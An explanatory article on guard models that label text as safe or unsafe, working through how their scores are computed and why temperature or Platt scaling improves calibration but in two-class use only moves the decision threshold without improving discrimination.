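# Can rescaling its scores repair an LLM safety classifier, or does it only move the decision threshold?

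## How a language model becomes a harmful-content classifier

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to check users' messages or the chatbot's replies, and many check both. The guard model gives each text a score, and the filter flags the text if its score is at or above a threshold.

Suppose such a filter flags too many harmless prompts. The operator can read the score behind every decision and has a few thousand hand-labelled prompts. An engineer proposes multiplying every score by one number, the slope, and adding another, the offset, choosing both so that the corrected scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This is called an affine correction. Fitting it takes seconds and doesn't require retraining the model. The operator wants to know whether the corrected filter will be any better at telling harmful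 prompts from harmless ones, or whether it will just flag fewer of both.

### From a text to a decision

Guard models can label a user's message on its own, which is called prompt classification, or label a chatbot's reply given the user's message, which is called response classification. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes most guard models as working in two stages, first labeling the content safe or unsafe, then assigning a category of harm only if it is unsafe. An LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict or a score, can do the same work without the special training.

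The process starts by placing the text inside an instruction. The template for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states the task, lists harm categories from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, includes the conversation, and requires the first line of the answer to read "safe" or "unsafe". Google's guard, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), uses an instruction with a single policy, such as one on hate speech, and the answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Google repeats the question for each type of harm and takes the highest probability as the overall score.

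A language model does not produce a word directly. It computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. For a safety filter only two of these logits matter. Call the logit of the "unsafe" label $u$ and the logit of the "safe" label $s$. The usual recipe ignores the rest of the vocabulary and shares out the whole probability between the two labels, a step called renormalisation:

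$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-s)}} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = u - s$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{u}$ gives the second. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and $z$ is the raw score. With $u = 12$ and $s = 9$, the raw score is 3 and the probability is about 0.95. With $u = 2$ and $s = -1$, the result is the same, because the probability depends only on the difference $u - s$.

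Inverting the formula gives the raw score as the log-odds, $z = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so each probability threshold corresponds to exactly one raw-score threshold. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to $z = 0$, 0.9 to about 2.2 and 0.99 to about 4.6. IBM's model card *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* gives an example in which a chatbot lists smelly things to hide in a friend's apartment. The guard model's probability of harm is 0.995, or $z \approx 5.3$.

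Only the difference between the two labels' logits matters. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so log-probabilities work just as well. A closed model can therefore act as a scoring judge if its API returns log-probabilities. For a comparison in *ShieldGemma*, Google sent its own instructions to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and converted the first token's log-probability into a probability of violation.

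Makers vary the recipe, and some of the variations matter to anyone who wants to correct the scores later. With $\ell$ for a token's log-probability, Google's formula is

$$\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/T}+2\alpha}$$

Google set $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ for its published results, which reduces the expression to $\sigma(z)$. With a positive $\alpha$, the score no longer depends on $z$ alone, because $\alpha$ pulls it towards one half when the model puts little probability on either word. If "Yes" has probability 0.009 and "No" has 0.001, the score is 0.9 with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.63 with $\alpha = 0.01$.

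IBM's sample code combines capitalised and lower-case spellings of each label, which is harmless, but it considers only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. If one label is not among them, the code substitutes a probability of $10^{-50}$, which makes the score practically zero or one even if the missing token ranked 21st. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses a simpler method, taking the probability of the first output token as the "unsafe" score and applying a threshold to it.

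### Which guard models give a score

An affine correction needs $z$, or a value from which the operator can calculate it. Access to $z$ depends less on the model than on how the operator runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its logits, even if the documented output is one word. Google's researchers counted WildGuard, an open guard model, among those that provide only a binary output, but Liu and colleagues computed probabilities for it from its label tokens in the way just described.

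Google and IBM both document how to get a score from their guard models. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists open text models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and an image model with 4 billion. Google describes the image model's output as the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens. IBM's sample code for Granite Guardian 3.3 requests log-probabilities, although the examples print only "yes" or "no". The newer version, described in Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, returns either a fast yes/no score or a full reasoning trace.

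Other makers document only the verdict, so developers who want the logits have to extract them from the model themselves. Llama Guard 4, a downloadable 12-billion-parameter model, answers with a label and, if the label is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which also has downloadable weights, returns a string of labels. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces open models in three sizes that use three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". It also introduces a streaming variant, which has a separate classification layer and labels a reply token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, also with open weights.

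Reasoning guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The two open-weight models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), for example, take a developer-written policy along with the text, and return a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. The verdict token still has a logit, but the reasoning before it has usually settled the answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8 percent of one reasoning guard's scores were zero or one.

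Developers do not always receive a score. Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a software wrapper around Meta's open models that leaves the score field empty, so a developer who uses it gets only a verdict and has nothing to rescale. Commercial moderation services often return scores, but Liu and colleagues excluded them from their study because outsiders cannot readily interpret those scores as probabilities. A developer could still fit a correction to them, but could no longer use the formula for $z$ to interpret them.

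### Measuring a filter

If 200 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the prevalence, or share of harmful texts in the traffic, is 2 percent. If the filter flags 160 of the 200, its recall is 80 percent and its miss rate is 20 percent. If it also flags 490 of the 9,800 benign prompts, its false-positive rate is 5 percent. About three in four flagged prompts are then harmless, because benign prompts far outnumber harmful ones.

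A false-positive rate depends on the mix of benign texts used to measure it. NVIDIA ran its Nemotron guard on three general benchmarks and assumed that every sample was safe. The guard flagged 0.1 percent of AI2D, 2.3 percent of MMMU and 5.8 percent of DocVQA (about 300 of 5,188 samples).

The false-positive rate and the recall together make up the operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The ROC curve plots every operating point as the threshold changes. Suppose two harmful texts have raw scores of 3 and 1, and three benign texts have scores of 2, −1 and −4. A threshold of 3 catches one of the harmful texts with no false positives. Lowering it to 1 catches both but also flags one of the three benign texts. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful text outscores a random benign one. Here that holds for five of the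 six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that ignored the text would get 0.5.

A guard used only for its verdicts can still offer more than one operating point. Qwen3Guard has two modes that use the same model and differ only in whether they count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team reports F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a chatbot, the largest model's F1 is 68.9 percent in strict mode and 82.8 percent in loose mode. On Aegis, another prompt benchmark, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 percent compared with 76.0 percent in loose mode.

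AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate harmful from benign texts, regardless of their actual values. A score is calibrated if its values match how often texts are harmful, so that about 80 of every 100 texts scored 0.8 are harmful. A score can do well on one measure and fail on the other. A filter that gave every prompt in the example above a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, since 2 percent of the prompts are harmful, but it would be useless for separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

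The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If 60 percent of predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 percent fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

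This definition of ECE, which Liu and colleagues use, can give an error of zero even when every score is too low. It groups texts by confidence in the predicted label, so a text with a 0.1 probability of being unsafe counts as 0.9 confident in "safe" and shares a bin with texts scored 0.9 unsafe. If a test set contains only these two groups, in equal numbers, and all the texts scored 0.9 are harmful along with 20 percent of those scored 0.1, then every score is 10 points too low. But the predictions are right 100 percent of the time in one group and 80 percent in the other, which averages to 90 percent and matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Binning by the probability of "unsafe" would show the 10-point gap in both groups.

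Log loss, which needs no bins, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. A harmful text scored 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 and one scored 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Unlike ECE, log loss also depends on discrimination. The useless filter that scores everything 0.02 has an ECE of zero but a log loss of 0.098, while a perfect filter would have a log loss of zero.

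### Three faults called bias

Calling a guard model's scores biased can mean any of three things, and an affine correction does not affect all three in the same way. The correct score for a text, $z^*$, is the log-odds that it is harmful. The table shows how made-up examples of each kind of bias affect the scoring of texts whose true probability of being harmful is 20, 50 or 80 percent.

| Fault | Raw score | True chance 20% | True chance 50% | True chance 80% |
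|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | $3z^*$ | 1.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Constant lean towards "safe" | $z^* - 1.39$ | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Error tied to alarming words: texts with such a word | $z^* + 1.39$ | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Error tied to alarming words: all other texts | $z^*$ | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Overconfidence pushes scores away from the middle, toward 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes no decisions. At a threshold of 0.9, the operator in this example believes the filter flags only near-certain cases, but it flags everything with a true chance of being harmful above roughly two-thirds. Overconfidence is common in guard models. On one test set, Liu and colleagues found that most predictions of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence of 90 percent or more.

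A constant lean moves every score the same way. It can come from the training data. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, borderline test texts went from "unsafe" to "safe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen guard models at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The smallest ShieldGemma seemed to lean toward "safe" on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies of which about half are unsafe. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking across all thresholds, was 90.9 percent, where random scores would get about 50. Its F1 at the threshold was only 26.2 percent, so the unsafe replies mostly outscored the safe ones, but few reached 0.5. At the same threshold, the model had an F1 of 70.8 percent on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, which suggests that the lean was not very constant across datasets.

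The remaining fault is an error whose size depends on the kind of text. WildGuard had one of the best average F1 scores in the tests by Lek and colleagues, yet it correctly labelled only 77 percent of a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Unlike the other two faults, this one puts texts in the wrong order. In the table, a prompt with an alarming word and a true chance of 20 percent scores 50, while an ordinary prompt with a true chance of 40 percent scores 40. But the fault can be hard to spot. If every prompt in the traffic contained an alarming word, the scores would look exactly as if the model had a constant lean towards "unsafe".

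Bias in the everyday sense, unfairness to particular groups, also belongs here because it makes the score depend on who is mentioned. Google tried to reduce it in ShieldGemma's training data by having a language model swap identity terms in the examples, such as one gender or nationality for another. People checked the results, and each new copy kept the original example's label.

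## Temperature, Platt, vector and matrix scaling

Temperature, Platt, vector and matrix scaling are four standard affine corrections for overconfidence or a constant bias. They differ in how many constants they fit, from just one to more than a million for a classifier with a thousand labels.

### The four formulas

Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a positive number $T$, the temperature, so the corrected probability is $\sigma(z/T)$. At $T = 2$, a raw score of 3 becomes 1.5, and the probability falls from 95 to 82 percent. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50 percent, and a temperature below 1 moves it away. Temperature scaling can therefore undo overconfidence ($T = 3$ would exactly repair the overconfident scores in the table above). It can't undo a constant lean, because a raw score of zero stays at zero whatever the temperature.

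Platt scaling adds an offset $b$, which gives $\sigma(az+b)$, where the slope $a$ replaces $1/T$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.39$, it exactly repairs the table's constant lean towards "safe".

With Qwen3Guard's three labels, each text gets a list of three logits. The softmax function turns $k$ logits into $k$ probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_k}}$$

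Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same $T$. Vector scaling gives each label its own slope and offset, so an engineer could lower the "controversial" logit without changing the other two. In matrix scaling, each corrected logit can also depend on the other labels' logits, so a high "unsafe" logit could raise or lower the corrected "controversial" logit.

| Correction | Corrected logits | Constants for $k$ labels | For 3 labels |
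|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $\mathbf{z}/T$ | 1 | 1 |
| Platt | $az+b$ | 2 (two labels only) | – |
| Vector | $v_i z_i + b_i$ for each label | $2k$ | 6 |
| Matrix | $W\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$ | $k^2+k$ | 12 |

Vector and matrix scaling can change which label scores highest, but temperature scaling never does. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear correction of the scores has this guarantee.

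Mattei and Loureiro write that matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling for two labels. This is true if the input is the difference $z = u - s$. If the two logits are separate inputs, the corrected score is $c_1u + c_2s + d$, which has three constants and can depend on how high both logits are as well as on their difference. An engineer who wants only a slope and an offset can subtract the logits before fitting.

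### Origins and early results

The one-constant version is the oldest. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a two-class model's probabilities were calibrated. A best-fitting slope below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much. Platt (1999) introduced the version with an offset in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. Support vector machines are classifiers whose scores are not probabilities, so Platt fitted a sigmoid to those scores after training.

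In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and introduced vector and matrix scaling. They trained image and text classifiers, fitted each correction on a validation set and measured ECE on a separate test set. The table shows some of their image results, all for ResNet-family networks.

| Image set | Labels | Images for fitting | Constants in matrix scaling | ECE before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
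|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 110 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| Birds | 200 | 2,897 | 40,200 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,001,000 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |

Matrix scaling failed on the larger label sets because it overfit, matching its constants to chance patterns in the fitting sample. On CIFAR-100, it had two constants for every image in that sample. Test error rose from 27.8 to 38.8 percent, so the correction damaged the predictions as well as the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with about 45 images per constant, it did little harm.

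Vector scaling was almost the same as temperature scaling because the fitted slopes of the different labels were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional" and that one constant was usually enough. In their two-label task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, temperature, vector and matrix scaling all cut the ECE from 6.63 to 1.84 percent. A guard model with two or three labels is much closer to this task than to ImageNet.

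### Fitting a slope and an offset

The engineer needs labelled texts that the model was not trained on. A model usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a slope fitted to those examples would be too steep. Platt suggested keeping 30 percent of the data out of training, or training on two thirds and fitting the sigmoid on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. The operator of a ready-made guard model can label some of the traffic it receives.

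Each labelled text goes through the unchanged model, which gives a raw score $z_i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a benign one. The engineer then looks for the slope and offset with the lowest average log loss:

$$L(a,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i\ln\sigma(az_i+b) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-\sigma(az_i+b)\big)\Big]$$

This function is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove this, and they show that the bowl has a flat direction only if every text has the same score. Any sound optimiser will therefore find the same answer. At the bottom, with $p_i$ for the corrected probabilities, two conditions hold:

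$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i z_i\,(p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The first condition makes the average corrected probability equal the share of harmful texts in the labelled sample. If the engineer labels equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, the average will be 50 percent, even if only 2 percent of real traffic is harmful.

Suppose 1,000 labelled prompts have a raw score of 4 and another 1,000 have a raw score of −4. The model gives them 98 and 2 percent probabilities of being harmful. But 73 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second are harmful, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1 and −2. Platt scaling can match both groups exactly by solving $4a + b = 1$ and $-4a + b = -2$, which gives a slope $a$ of about 0.37 and an offset $b$ of about −0.5. The best temperature, about 2.8, gives probabilities of 80.5 and 19.5 percent. Both are 7.5 points too high, because temperature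 scaling has removed the overconfidence but not the bias towards "unsafe".

The calculation can still run into numerical problems. Lin and colleagues found that Platt's published procedure might not converge, and on one of their two datasets it produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem. One source of error is computing $1-p$, which loses most of its significant digits when $p$ is very close to 1, as it often is for a guard model.

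Extreme scores can also distort the fit. The placeholder probability of $10^{-50}$ in IBM's sample code corresponds to a raw score of about 115 or −115. At a slope of 1, one harmful text with a raw score of −115 adds as much to the loss as about 500 harmful texts given a probability of 0.8. The fit would flatten the slope for all texts to reduce that one loss, so it makes sense to cap such scores before fitting.

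The formula should receive raw scores, not probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that a classifier's probabilities need a transformation such as the log-odds before Platt scaling. If an engineer instead applies $\sigma(ap+b)$ to the probability $p$, the corrected log-odds stay between $b$ and $a+b$, and texts scored 0.99 and 0.9999 get almost the same corrected score. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions, along with many other correction methods, in a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments. On the largest set of two-class tasks, Platt scaling of the probabilities made the predictions worse than no correction, while Platt scaling of the log-odds was among the three best methods on average.

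The slope also has to be positive, since a negative one would rank the most harmful-looking texts as the safest. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) enforces this by writing $a = e^{\alpha}$ and fitting $\alpha$, which can be any number. The constraint rarely matters, because without it the fitted slope is negative only if the harmful texts in the sample have a lower average score than the benign ones. In that case, the constrained slope shrinks towards zero and every text gets nearly the same probability. An engineer who sees this should check for swapped labels.

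In a small sample, the slope can instead grow without limit. If every harmful text scores higher than every benign one, a steeper slope, with the offset adjusted to match, always lowers the log loss. Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding result for temperature scaling. A single best temperature exists if the model gets at least one labelled text wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature is zero, and every corrected probability becomes 0 or 1. A filter that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 labelled texts right in a sample of that size. Fitting a temperature to those 20 texts would then turn all its probabilities into 0 or 1, even though it still gets 5 percent of texts wrong.

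One remedy that Mattei and Loureiro mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can't raise the model's confidence. Platt's remedy was to soften the labels. With $N_+$ harmful and $N_-$ benign texts, the targets become

$$\frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

in place of 1 and 0. For 10 harmful and 40 benign texts, the targets are 0.917 and 0.024. Lin and colleagues prove that a finite best slope and offset then always exist. For 2,000 harmful texts the target is 0.9995, so the softening fades away when the engineer no longer needs it.

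### When a slope and an offset are exactly right

Even with unlimited labels, Platt scaling may not fit perfectly. The ideal correction would replace each raw score with the true log-odds of harm among texts with that score. By Bayes' rule, with $\pi$ for the prevalence and $f_1$ and $f_0$ for the distributions of harmful and benign scores, these are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid z)}{P(\text{benign}\mid z)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}$$

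Platt scaling is exactly right if the last term is a straight line in $z$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work this out for Gaussian scores, meaning scores that follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) reaches the same result. Let the harmful scores have mean $\mu_1$, the benign scores mean $\mu_0$, and both the same variance $v$. Then

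$$\ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \frac{(z-\mu_0)^2-(z-\mu_1)^2}{2v} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}\,z \;-\; \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2v}$$

The $z^2$ terms cancel, which leaves a slope and an offset:

$$a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2v}$$

With means of 4 and −4, a variance of 16 and half the texts harmful, the slope is 0.5 and the offset is zero, so a temperature of 2 is enough to calibrate the scores. If only 2 percent of the texts are harmful, the slope is still 0.5 but the offset is −3.9, and temperature scaling can't add an offset.

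The scores don't have to be Gaussian. Platt chose the sigmoid because the scores of his support vector machines looked exponential, and the logarithm of the ratio of two exponential curves is also a straight line. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers with many inputs, Platt scaling becomes calibrated as the held-out sample grows, under certain conditions. One condition is that the S-shaped curve is close to the probit, as a rescaled sigmoid is.

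If the two groups have different variances, $v_1$ for harmful texts and $v_0$ for benign ones, the $z^2$ terms no longer cancel:

$$\ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \Big(\frac{1}{2v_0}-\frac{1}{2v_1}\Big)z^2 + \Big(\frac{\mu_1}{v_1}-\frac{\mu_0}{v_0}\Big)z + \text{constant}$$

This is a parabola, so it rises on one side and falls on the other. Suppose harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, benign scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and there are equal numbers of each. The chance of harm peaks at 89 percent at a raw score of 3.5, then falls to 34 percent at a raw score of 6, because the benign scores are spread out enough that more of them than harmful scores get that high. Platt scaling with a positive slope would always rate a text scoring 6 as more dangerous than one scoring 3.5. If the harmful scores have the larger spread, the curve turns at the low end instead, and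 a very low score means a higher chance of harm than a moderately low one.

Researchers before Platt had fitted two Gaussians with separate variances in this way. Platt objected that real scores are often not Gaussian and that the resulting probabilities could fall as the score rose. For a guard model, such a drop could be real, for example if harmless prompts with alarming wording get the most extreme scores. It could also be an artefact, because the formula extends the curve to scores for which the engineer has hardly any labels.

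Berta and colleagues tested whether the extra $z^2$ term helps in 2,184 experiments on two-class tabular data. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by an average of 0.0142, Platt scaling (a slope and an offset) by 0.0154, and the quadratic version by 0.0181. Only the quadratic version beat all the other methods by a statistically significant margin, and Platt scaling was statistically tied with temperature scaling. With few labels, all three did about equally well. In *CalArena*, they again found the quadratic version among the best on average, but Platt scaling came first on image classifiers. They did not test language models, so a guard-model operator with plenty of labels would have to try both Platt scaling and the quadratic version.

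### Matrix scaling with penalties

Guo and colleagues expected that a correction with tens of thousands of constants would overfit a small sample even with regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large constants. The later work by Berta and colleagues gives a more hopeful picture. Their method, structured matrix scaling, first fits a temperature and then fits small departures from it:

$$\text{corrected logits} = \big(I + \operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{v}) + M\big)\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

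Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the logits after temperature scaling and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ adjusts each label's own slope, the off-diagonal matrix $M$ lets labels influence one another, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds the offsets. If all three are zero, only the temperature remains. The engineer minimises the average log loss plus a separate penalty for each group of constants:

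$$\frac{k}{n}\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2 + \frac{k}{n}\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 + \frac{k(k-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2$$

A constant moves away from zero only if doing so lowers the log loss by more than it adds in penalty. With 3 labels and 300 texts, the penalty weights are 0.01 for the offsets and slopes and 0.02 for $M$. With 100 labels and 5,000 images, they are 0.02 and 1.98, so the 9,900 off-diagonal constants stay close to zero unless the data strongly support nonzero values. More labelled examples weaken all the penalties. Fitting the temperature first puts more and less confident models on a common scale, so the same weights work for both. Berta and colleagues also tuned the weights on half of their datasets, but the tuned weights did about as well as these defaults on the other half.

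The comparison covered 1,365 experiments on tabular data with more than two labels. Dirichlet calibration, which appears in the table, is an earlier version of matrix scaling with penalties.

| Correction | Average change in log loss |
|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.0148 |
| Vector, no penalty | −0.0053 |
| Vector, structured penalties | −0.0174 |
| Matrix, no penalty | +0.0642 |
| Matrix, Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 |
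| Matrix, structured penalties | −0.0210 |

Berta and colleagues used their own code for the temperature result. The original code by Guo and colleagues had a convergence fault and raised the log loss by 0.0278 on average. Guo and colleagues fixed the fault after Berta's group reported it.

How much the extra constants help depends on the model. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the log loss of a 110-layer ResNet by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling cut it by 0.608, so a single constant produced nearly all of the improvement. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised the ResNet's log loss by more than 35. For LeNet, a much smaller and older network, temperature scaling cut the log loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling cut it by 0.273. The finding that miscalibration has only one dimension therefore holds for some networks but not others.

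In the multi-label part of *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues ranked structured matrix scaling first on average, while matrix scaling without penalties barely improved on temperature scaling. Structured matrix scaling's advantage was smaller on datasets with few labels. With three labels, the number Qwen3Guard uses, it lost more often than it won against a method that fits a smooth curve to each label separately.

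Penalised matrix scaling has also worked on language models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied it to three versions of a model that answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Using only 200 labelled questions and a penalty that kept $W$ close to the identity matrix, the scaling cut ECE by 40 to 64 percent and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points. MMLU questions have four answer options, so the correction had only 20 constants to fit.

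## Why a two-class correction amounts to a moved threshold

Platt scaling can make a guard model's probabilities far more accurate without making the model any better at telling harmful texts from benign ones. As long as the slope is positive, the corrected model at any threshold flags exactly the texts that the raw model would flag at some other threshold.

### The proof and an example

The corrected filter flags a text if $\sigma(az+b) \ge t$. Write $\operatorname{logit}(t) = \ln\big(t/(1-t)\big)$ for the log-odds of the threshold. The sigmoid always rises, so taking the log-odds of both sides preserves the inequality:

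$$\sigma(az+b) \ge t \iff az+b \ge \operatorname{logit}(t) \iff z \ge \frac{\operatorname{logit}(t)-b}{a}$$

The last step divides by $a$, which keeps the direction of the inequality only if $a$ is positive. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the text, so it is a threshold on the raw score. Conversely, a raw threshold of $k$ gives the same filter as a corrected threshold of $\sigma(ak+b)$, so the raw and corrected scores allow the same operating points.

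Suppose a guard model's raw scores $z$ are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 for benign texts and 18 for harmful ones. Both groups have a standard deviation of 6, and half the texts are harmful. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, or $z \ge 0$, the model catches 99.9 percent of the harmful texts but also flags 84 percent of the benign ones.

With equal variances, the formulas for Gaussian scores give the exact ideal slope $a = (18-6)/36 = 1/3$ and offset $b = -(18^2-6^2)/72 = -4$. The corrected score is $z/3 - 4$, which is zero at $z = 12$. At the same threshold of 0.5, the filter now flags 16 percent of the benign texts and 84 percent of the harmful ones. An engineer who left the scores alone and raised the raw threshold from 0 to 12 would flag exactly the same texts.

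| Raw threshold | As a raw probability | As a corrected probability | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.12 | 50% | 98% |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 19.96 | 0.999999998 | 0.934 | 1% | 37% |

### What stays the same

The two filters share all their operating points, so they have the same ROC curve. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) proves this for any increasing transformation of a score. The proof extends to the precision-recall curve, because precision depends only on the prevalence and the operating point's true and false positive rates.

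The correction can't change the AUROC either, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This never reverses the order of a harmful text's score and a benign one's. It also never creates a tie, which *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) counts as half a correct pair. In the example, the gap between a random harmful score and a random benign one has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 8.5, so it is positive 92 percent of the time. The correction divides both the mean and the standard deviation by 3, so the AUROC stays at 0.92.

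The same cancellation occurs at any fixed false-positive rate. Flagging only 1 percent of benign texts requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. The harmful mean is 2 standard deviations above the benign mean, so a harmful text is flagged only if it scores more than 0.33 standard deviations above the harmful mean, and 37 percent do. This calculation doesn't involve $a$ or $b$, so refitting the correction won't help an operator who needs a 1 percent false-positive rate and finds 37 percent recall too low. *proxymate* (2026), which gives a short proof that the AUROC is invariant, recommends retraining, new input features or a different model when a score ranks texts poorly.

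Human reviewers who work down a queue from the highest score to the lowest will also see the texts in the same order as before. If the queue starts with the texts closest to 50 percent, temperature scaling still keeps the order, but an offset can change it because it moves the 50 percent point to a different raw score. In the example, texts with probabilities between 40 and 60 percent before the correction have raw scores close to 0, and only about 2 percent of them are harmful. After the correction, texts in that probability range have raw scores between 10.8 and 13.2, and half of them are harmful. These cases are much more informative for reviewers, who could also have found them without the correction by selecting that range of raw scores.

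### Temperature changes nothing at 0.5

For temperature scaling, the equivalent raw threshold is $T \cdot \operatorname{logit}(t)$, which is zero at $t = 0.5$ whatever the temperature. At any other fixed $t$, a temperature other than 1 moves the raw threshold. With $T = 3$ and $t = 0.9$, the raw threshold in the example rises from 2.2 to 6.6. The filter then flags 46 percent of benign texts instead of 74 percent, and 97.1 percent of harmful texts instead of 99.6 percent. With the same temperature and $t = 0.1$, the raw threshold falls from −2.2 to −6.6, and the filter flags 98 percent of benign texts instead of 91 percent.

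*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Platt's slope as rescaling the score and its offset as shifting the decision boundary. That description fits a model with a raw boundary at zero and a threshold of 0.5, but at $t = 0.9$ the slope also shifts the boundary.

A guard model can call a reply safe and a paraphrase of the same reply unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applied temperature scaling to several guard models, including two sizes of Llama Guard 3. It points out that one shared temperature can't create or remove such disagreements at a threshold of 0.5, because every score stays on the same side of the threshold.

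*PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of temperature scaling on detectors for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. Its 1,472 harmless test prompts discuss security topics in language that resembles an attack. Two small language models fine-tuned as detectors, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures of 2.02 and 1.82. Scaling roughly halved their expected calibration error, from about 1.1 to 0.5 percent, but didn't change the share of harmless prompts they flagged at a threshold of 0.5, which stayed at 38.25 percent for DeBERTa and 47.02 percent for DistilBERT. *Safety-Flag* (2026) likewise found that temperature changed no verdicts by general-purpose models.

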